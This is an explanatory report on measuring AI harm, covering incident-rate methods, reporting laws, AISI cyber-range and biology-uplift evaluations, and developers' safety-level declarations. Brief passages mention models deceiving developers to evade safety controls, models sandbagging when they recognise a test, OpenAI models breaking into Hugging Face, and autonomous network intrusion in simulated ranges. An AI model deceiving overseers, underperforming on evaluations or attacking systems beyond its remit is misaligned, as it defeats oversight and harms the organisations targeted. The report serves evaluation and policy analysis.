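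The method ends by labeling each harm according to how exposure and harm per exposure are changing. A harm is "escalating" if both are growing, "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is growing, and "receding" if neither is growing. The labels don't show how large the harm is. Chatbot conversations about self-harm are labeled "mitigating" even though, on the same estimates, 1.6 million more of them went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

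The method works less well for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on cyberattacks and deepfake scams and could not classify either. The right denominator would be the number of attempts, but attackers don't disclose theirs, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. For voice-clone fraud, the researchers had to use the number of people who might be targeted, which they call "a rather weak denominator". This gap is serious because the recorded count has grown most for fraud.

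### Weighing incidents by severity

Even a perfect incident rate would count a scratched bus shelter and a death as one event each. The MIT tracker tries to address this by having a language model read the reports on each incident and rate how serious the harm was in several categories, such as physical or financial. Readers can then chart only the incidents above a chosen severity.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of these ratings. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the software, and then settled their differences to produce an agreed answer for each. MIT compared eight models with the agreed answers. For severity, it measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

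κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31 on severity, and 0.56 on which risk level of the EU's AI Act an incident would fall under. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' score on severity without any changes to their instructions. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. MIT then had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With those added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human scores on all five of the classifications tested. It was also the most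 consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time when it re-rated an incident, against 69% for the least consistent, Haiku 4.5.

MIT concludes that language models can viably classify incidents, and that seems right for sorting them into broad types. For severity, the result mostly reflects a low standard of comparison. Two informed people reading the same reports scored only 0.31 for agreement, so matching them doesn't make a rating reliable. The models also had an easier target than the reviewers did, because they were compared with an answer two people had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. And MIT revised the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it then tested them. It plans a larger study and will hold some incidents back to check the results.

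A severity-weighted total would also need a numerical weight for each severity level. The ratings only rank harms, so someone would have to decide whether one severe incident equals ten minor ones or ten thousand, and that choice could determine whether the total rises or falls. The tracker already offers separate counts of incidents above each level, which avoid this problem.

Sorting by type has been more useful so far. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious users, particularly scams and disinformation, rose eightfold from 2022, while AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Incidents of people being harmed through their relationship with a chatbot rose. In MIT's figures, the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a system's lack of ability shrank. MIT warns that voluntary reporting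 biases the sample, so some of these shifts may reflect what editors and journalists were looking for. But if the trends do differ this much, the overall total and any single rate calculated from it would combine types of incident that are moving in opposite directions.

### What disease surveillance offers

Public health agencies have long worked with counts that depend on who sees a doctor and which doctors file reports. Simon Mylius, who worked on the MIT tracker, and several colleagues have been adapting public health methods to AI. He also co-wrote the framework behind the self-harm example. Its four-part question serves as a case definition, which in an outbreak specifies the symptoms, places and dates that make a patient a case, so that different hospitals count cases the same way.

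A second method is to use sentinel sites. For influenza, an agency recruits a fixed set of clinics to record every case they see and their total number of patients. The clinics miss most of the country's cases, but they miss about the same share each year, and their patient counts provide the denominator for a rate. For AI, the sentinel sites could be a group of hospitals, banks or government offices that log how often they use AI systems and every failure of those systems. Government offices might be the easiest to recruit. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, argues that governments, as large users of AI, have their own interest in collecting reports of accidents and malfunctions.

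The third method corrects for late reports. If 60% of incidents normally reach the database within three months, and it holds 60 for the latest quarter, the best estimate of the final number is 60/0.6, or 100. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting and used it for AIDS and COVID-19. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) applies it to cyber incidents, using data from the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide. The method works only while the pattern of delay stays the same. If an editor spends a summer searching old Kosovan newspapers, as Atherton did in 2026, the corrected counts will show a trend produced by his searching.

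*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on self-driving cars, one of the few areas with a good independent record. California requires every company testing such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and the miles its cars drive each year. The paper compared those reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

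The monthly counts from the two sources hardly agreed. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, and allowing for slow reporting didn't raise it much. The researchers also used the same rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the official reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is a kappa of (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.06. Some of the mismatch may come from differences in coverage, since the database series appears to include Tesla crashes and crashes outside California. The paper also counts 85 months in a period that lasted 74 by its own dates. Still, the database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of those months, while California recorded collisions throughout.

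Abraham and colleagues could also calculate a rate because mileage was available. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's count was roughly flat and the number of incidents per million miles fell. They take this as a sign that the growth of driving, not rising danger, explains the incidents. They may well be right, but there were so few incidents that a decline this size could easily be chance (p = 0.27), even though mileage is the best denominator in the field.

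No official record exists for deepfakes, so the paper measures exposure by how many people had starred eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars indicate programmers' interest in a tool but don't measure how many fakes people made with it.

McGregor, who founded the database and co-wrote the paper, presented the work in May 2026 at a workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards agency. His slide on it concluded, "Nowcasting is possible! But also super hard". Abraham and colleagues don't trust their statistics alone to set a phase, so they want panels of experts to look at the data, add what they know about the industry, and declare the phase of each harm, as health authorities do for an epidemic. There is clearly an audience for such declarations. Four days after Atherton wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model", the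 *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found it taking place on an industrial scale. But a panel's declaration is a judgement, so readers would have to trust the panel as well as the data.

Forecasts of incident counts, like the counts themselves, partly reflect how many incidents the press covers and how many the database's editors can enter. If the annual total kept growing by 55% a year, it would reach about 3,300 in 2030, nine times the figure for 2025. The press would have to cover nine times as many incidents, and the database, which struggles for funding, would have to enter more than 60 a week. A forecast of the rate of harm for one type of system would be more useful, but somebody has to measure that rate first.

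### What the law makes companies report

California's crash reports worked as a check because companies had to file them. Three newer laws also require reporting of some AI incidents: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act; and the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or policing, and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | What the public will see |
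|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers, to New York State | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | No duty to publish the reports |
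| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish or combine the reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish the reports |

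Under SB 53, according to the National Law Review, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. Developers and members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. California must publish the anonymised summaries, the National Law Review notes, and the first official figures on AI incidents may come from there this winter. Mengesha and colleagues describe both state laws as having no public disclosure requirement, which is right about individual reports but not about California's summaries. It is less clear whether New York will publish anything similar. European figures on high-risk systems will take longer,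 because the EU has postponed the main rules for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

These thresholds are so high that California will probably receive very few reports, and a rise from four one year to seven the next could easily be chance. The thresholds also exclude some incidents that most people would call serious. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law so that developers must monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

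Broader reporting will be hard to get. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, admits that after eight years, companies and governments are still not sharing incident data as he had hoped, and he blames liability. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may be writing evidence for the victim's lawyer, so those who know most about a failure have the strongest reason not to record it. Governments find it politically awkward to collect data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor suggests that they start with security incidents, where companies are already used to sharing information. He sees an opportunity in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the relevant terms and begin with voluntary reporting. This may be the most realistic way to start, but it would delay reporting on suicides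 and wrongful arrests, where the liability is greatest.

### Where a rate would pass

The rate of collisions per million miles driven by self-driving cars in California already meets most of the requirements for an indicator of this kind. It has a written definition, and companies are legally required to report both their collisions and their miles driven. A second team could repeat the calculation. The public understands the rate, since people are used to judging cars by their crashes, and can compare it with the rate for human drivers. That comparison matters because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, a full account of AI harm has to subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse.

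Anyone can rework the chatbot self-harm estimate from its published assumptions and get nearly the same totals, so it is measurable in that sense. It is less credible, because the two most important inputs come from OpenAI, which benefits from a low estimate. An outside auditor with access to a random sample of conversations from several companies could fix much of that problem. Fraud and cyberattacks, the fastest-growing part of the count, have no usable denominator yet. A survey asking people whether they have been victims would probably help more there than any refinement of the incident data.

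A public chart would therefore need to show several rates of harm, with the total harm beside each. Rates and totals can move in opposite directions, as they did for chatbots in 2025, and people need them for different decisions. A parent deciding whether to let a child use a chatbot needs to know the harm per conversation, while a health service deciding how many counsellors to hire needs to know how many people are harmed.

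The reporting laws cover incidents but not usage, so they do little to provide the denominator needed to calculate rates of harm. California's rules for self-driving cars require companies to report both. Lawmakers could likewise require each AI developer to report its yearly number of conversations and agent tasks along with its incidents. Developers must already track most of this to run their services and bill their customers.

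## Published tests of dangerous capabilities

Rates of harm can only count harm that has already happened, so testers also test what harm models could do. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, they give a model a harmless task that resembles part of a disaster and record how far it gets. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with other tools, such as web search. Testers also study what models do without instruction, but those tests measure behaviour rather than capability.

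Developers evaluate their own models, and specialist companies and government institutes run other evaluations. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government established in 2023, publishes some of the most detailed results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 leading systems, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology.

### From a feared harm to a published score

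Testers start from a harm they fear, such as a criminal with little skill telling a model to break into a company's network and leaving it to do the rest. They can't try this on a real company, so they need a substitute task. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network known as a cyber range. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the range, in which the model has to steal data from a protected internal database. To reach the data, it must map the network, steal login details, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours.

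The testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model, because a determined criminal would do the same. AISI supplies a standard kit of hacking tools and lets the model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The testing software also condenses the record of earlier work so that a long attempt still fits in the model's memory. AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached the token limit. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers stopped too early.

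The score is the number of steps completed, or the share of attempts that reach the last step. A score can trigger action only if there is a threshold, and developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model has reached a higher risk level. Someone then decides whether to publish the result, when, and in how much detail.

### The Last Ones

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

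This looks as if the model's success rate doubled in a month, but ten attempts are too few to show that. One way to see the problem is to calculate a 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the attempts reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. A true success rate of 45% would fit both results.

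Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so the difference is worth testing directly. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

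The newer checkpoint may still be better. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all 10 attempts there, the difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.21).

The average number of steps uses more of the data, because an attempt that reaches step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 3. But the steps are not equally hard, so a model that completes 22 of them is not necessarily 69% of the way to taking over a network. It might never complete the 23rd, however long it runs.

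AISI limits what it concludes from a model finishing the range, because the network had no human defenders and little of the defensive software that companies often run. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that this test doesn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

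### The nearest thing to a danger curve

AISI also publishes the trend in a cyber version of METR's time horizon, which uses short, self-contained hacking tasks and a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cyber time horizon was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

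The newest models are hard to measure partly because the tests include few long tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The tests can't measure the limit of a model that never fails, so the top of the error bar for the newest models is very high. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, or about $6 of computing at the price it later paid to run one of OpenAI's models. It says that without this limit, success rates are so high that it couldn't calculate a time horizon.

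AISI's cyber curve is the closest thing to a chart of rising danger that any government publishes, but it still measures capability. AISI estimates that METR's software time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, nearly the same as its own figure for hacking. Plotting the two curves side by side, as capability and danger, would show the public much the same information twice. Hacking is a more worrying subject, but neither curve shows who can use the model or what would stop them.

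AISI also measures access more directly by comparing the hacking skill of the best closed models with that of the best open ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since found a smaller one. If the gap holds, criminals will have something similar on their own computers less than a year after a closed model gets a worrying score. Tracking both kinds of model together is therefore more useful as a leading indicator than tracking either alone.

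### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors for attacks. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

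The testers told each model only its objective, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research section. Unlike The Last Ones, the network had no planted route to that goal. The models guessed how the defences worked, designed experiments to test their guesses, and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

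GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Small samples are much less of a problem when results differ this much. Even three failures by Sol against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.002).

| Range | Model | Result published | Attempts that succeeded | 95% Wilson interval |
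|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

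The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These costs are too low to be the main reason for running only ten or twelve attempts, although Mythos Preview may have cost more per token.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it did not work in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services directly, when AISI had meant them to break into other machines first. But a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That describes the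 models' skill better than the danger to companies, many of which have people watching for intruders.

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh urged organisations to reassess their defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also warned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

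### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A model can attack a network by itself but cannot physically grow a virus, so biological tests must either involve people or replace laboratory work with written questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial with people.

The study recruited 153 novices around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received training only in safety and in how to use language models. They were given goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of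 growth, and had to work out the materials and methods themselves.

The five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

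Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The language-model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On this result alone, the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial revealed little about its main question because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

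The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. With it, they estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The language-model group also did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), took about six days less to succeed at it, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

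Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which seems fair for a typical novice using mid-2025 models. The trial makes a large uplift unlikely, but a twofold uplift remains quite possible, and so does no uplift. Those models are now more than a year old, and there appears to be no public repeat of the trial with newer ones.

### How a high score and a null trial can both be true

When the trial began, language models were already beating experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that the two findings differ partly because experts write the test questions, which already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice at a laboratory bench has to know what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the procedure by hand. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the DNA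 task, and people who used the models asked for the correct materials no more often than the others did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Some of the gap may also come from how people used the models. Two in five people in the language-model group never uploaded a picture. More practice might have helped, although those who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

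A small trial can also miss an effect on one stage of a long process. In a hypothetical example, 40% of novices can find a workable plan on the internet, 80% can with a language model, and only one in ten of those with a plan can carry it out. The model doubles the share of people with a plan, but overall success rises only from 4% to 8%. In a trial of this size, that would mean about three successes in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

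AISI's own biology results fit this explanation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. That effect is far larger than a factor of 1.4, but it is for writing a plan, not carrying it out. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI help could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the Boston trial. The trial's methods are public in great detail, so outsiders can assess it more easily than an internal study.

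Cyberattacks show a similar gap between what testers measure and what criminals do. The NCSC has recorded several real intrusions since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous AI hacking tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which cites TechCrunch. The attackers mostly tried easily guessed passwords on systems open to the internet, faster than a person could, and found no new software flaws. Some of the tools are free to download. A test like Zero Energy measures the most sophisticated attack a model can manage, but much of the present damage seems to come from large numbers of simple attacks.

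### Problems with the tests

The most visible problem is that models keep reaching the top of the scale. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. In July 2026 the British and US institutes compared models using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI announced a score of 100% on it that September in *GPT-6 Astra*.

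Testers reply that they can build harder tests, and models still score well below the maximum on some existing ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, describes a set of challenges that use real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at the lower three levels, by 63% to 14%, 30% to 15%, and 39% to 17%. Neither model solved anything at the top level, "Elite". The levels are not a reliable scale of difficulty, because both models scored higher on the third level, "Hard", than on the second, and Sol also scored higher on it than on the first, "Easy".

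Moving to harder tests also makes it harder to track a trend, because a score on Zero Energy can't be compared directly with a score on The Last Ones. Testers can partly fix this by running older models on each new test, as AISI did with Sol, but if every older model fails, the results don't show how much newer models have improved.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then performed worse than it could, testers would underestimate the danger. Because a model can fail a task that it is able to do, a pass is stronger evidence of ability than a fail is of inability, provided that the test is sound. Zero Energy's router mistake shows why that condition matters, since it let the models skip part of the work that AISI had meant to test.

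Readers also see only the results that somebody chose to publish. AISI made its estimate of 4.7 months in February 2026 and published it in May. Testers may have good reasons to withhold results, especially biological ones whose details could help an attacker, but a developer may also have worse reasons. The best protection is for researchers to commit publicly before they know the answer, as Hong and colleagues did by registering their main outcome. They then published a null result that fell short of their own forecast.

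The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial. Its members would presumably welcome evidence that their models give little help with viruses. The Forum had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design. The judging was blinded and the plan was registered in advance, so it is hard to see how the Forum could have influenced the result.

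Developers that publish safety results seldom use the same tests. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results the developers of seven leading models had reported. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine tests of general capability, but only 5 of 63 on nine tests of safety and responsible AI. Three of those five were for one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

This comparison makes dangerous-capability testing look somewhat worse than it is. Several of the nine safety benchmarks cover other subjects, such as bias or factual accuracy, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run many tests of their own. But a private test can't show whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's, and a published score on a test that only one developer uses is only slightly more useful for that comparison.

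### A score that is also an advertisement

These evaluations are more measurable than incident counts because each has a written task and a definite rule for success, and testers can repeat it as often as they can afford. The main obstacle for a second team is getting the same model. Only OpenAI can supply a version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off, so nobody can repeat the Zero Energy test without OpenAI's agreement. Open models don't have this problem. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives joint British and American results on ExploitBench for a model anyone can download. The two institutes named the benchmark, included several models for comparison and gave 95% confidence intervals, which is the best format any government has used so far.

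A test's credibility depends on who runs it. AISI doesn't sell models, and it devotes much of its Zero Energy report to reasons for caution. It relies on developers for early access, which might make it reluctant to embarrass them, although the December result was probably uncomfortable for OpenAI. AISI has not yet reported how other companies' models perform on the same range, so the result shows that two OpenAI models are dangerous in this respect, but not that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors'.

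A developer's own scores are harder to interpret, because a high score can help sell the model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench alongside its mathematics results, as one of the things the model excels at. A security company choosing a model would take that score as a recommendation. The same ambiguity affects METR's time horizon, and it means the public can't rely on developers to present a dangerous capability as bad news.

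The Zero Energy result attracted attention, mainly because it made a good story. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* contrasts the five months AISI spent building the range with the five hours the model needed to defeat it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat the range. Five hours was the fastest run, and the median was three times as long. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, described Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI describes The Last Ones. Readers may remember that an AI model broke into something difficult, but they would struggle to say how this differed from the break-in AISI had announced in April.

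An uplift trial would give a clearer picture because it compares people who have a model with people who don't, and a bigger advantage for those with the model is clearly worse. Repeating the Boston trial every year or two, with the same tasks and the latest models, would show whether the gap between the groups was growing. Detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6% would take more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Repeat trials would also be slow. The Boston trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, by which time the developers had replaced most of the models in it.

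## Developers' declarations that a model needs stronger safeguards

A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation has consequences only once someone decides how to respond. Several of the largest AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that define levels of dangerous ability in advance and commit the developer to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and it began to release the model two days later.

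### From test results to a declaration

Developers first define the threshold in writing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

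Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer itself, and it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

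The developer then makes an internal decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, according to the company's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.

The level then determines the safeguards. OpenAI requires them for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because such a model could do damage from inside the company. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often, limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and added software that checks the model's reasoning and can stop the model mid-task. Refusal is Astra's first layer of defence. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking,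 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%.

Finally, OpenAI published its conclusion. An outsider can follow all of these steps but can't repeat them. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and the announcement describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Experts led those assessments, so it's also hard to tell how much the model did without help. A second team with the same results could reasonably have asked for more evidence before rating the model above "High", the next level down.

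### The scales of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three developers' scales serve a similar purpose but differ in content. Anthropic's current definitions come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI defined its High level for cybersecurity in an earlier post on its defences. Google DeepMind's policy is its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | Covers cyberattacks? |
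|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: gives significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use a chemical or biological weapon | CB-2: takes the place of the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | No |
| OpenAI (cybersecurity) | High: attacks well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on them | Yes |
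| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold: test results suggest that the model may be close to a Critical Capability Level | Critical Capability Level: without safeguards, the model could pose a severe risk | Yes |

OpenAI also has High and Critical levels for biology and for AI that improves itself. Anthropic has two further thresholds, one for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work and one for AI that automates research.

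Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so comparing its declarations with OpenAI's is misleading. Anyone who looked only at declared levels would conclude that OpenAI's models threaten computer networks and Anthropic's don't. But no result on AISI's hacking tests could have moved Claude Mythos Preview up Anthropic's scale. Anthropic restricts hacking by other means. When someone asks Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, for help that its cyber filters block, Anthropic's apps pass the request to a less capable model.

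### The declarations so far

Anthropic made the first of these declarations in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Under ASL-3, filters check requests and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls protect the model's weights from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's secure computers, so a thief would need a long time to copy out the very large weights, and the security team would have a chance to notice.

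OpenAI then gave precautionary High ratings to ChatGPT agent in biology and GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it confirmed the rating in September. OpenAI's most recent Critical rating went to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security professionals, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*.

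| Date | Model | Declaration | How sure the developer was |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | Had not determined that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Treated it as High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Treated it as High as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Found CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models |
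| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Concluded that it met the definition |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Had "some uncertainty" |
| After September 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | Gave the rating at release |

The entry for Mythos 5.1 comes from the report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic also placed two less capable models at CB-1 but not CB-2. It classified Claude Opus 5 in that model's *System Card* (2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 later in September.

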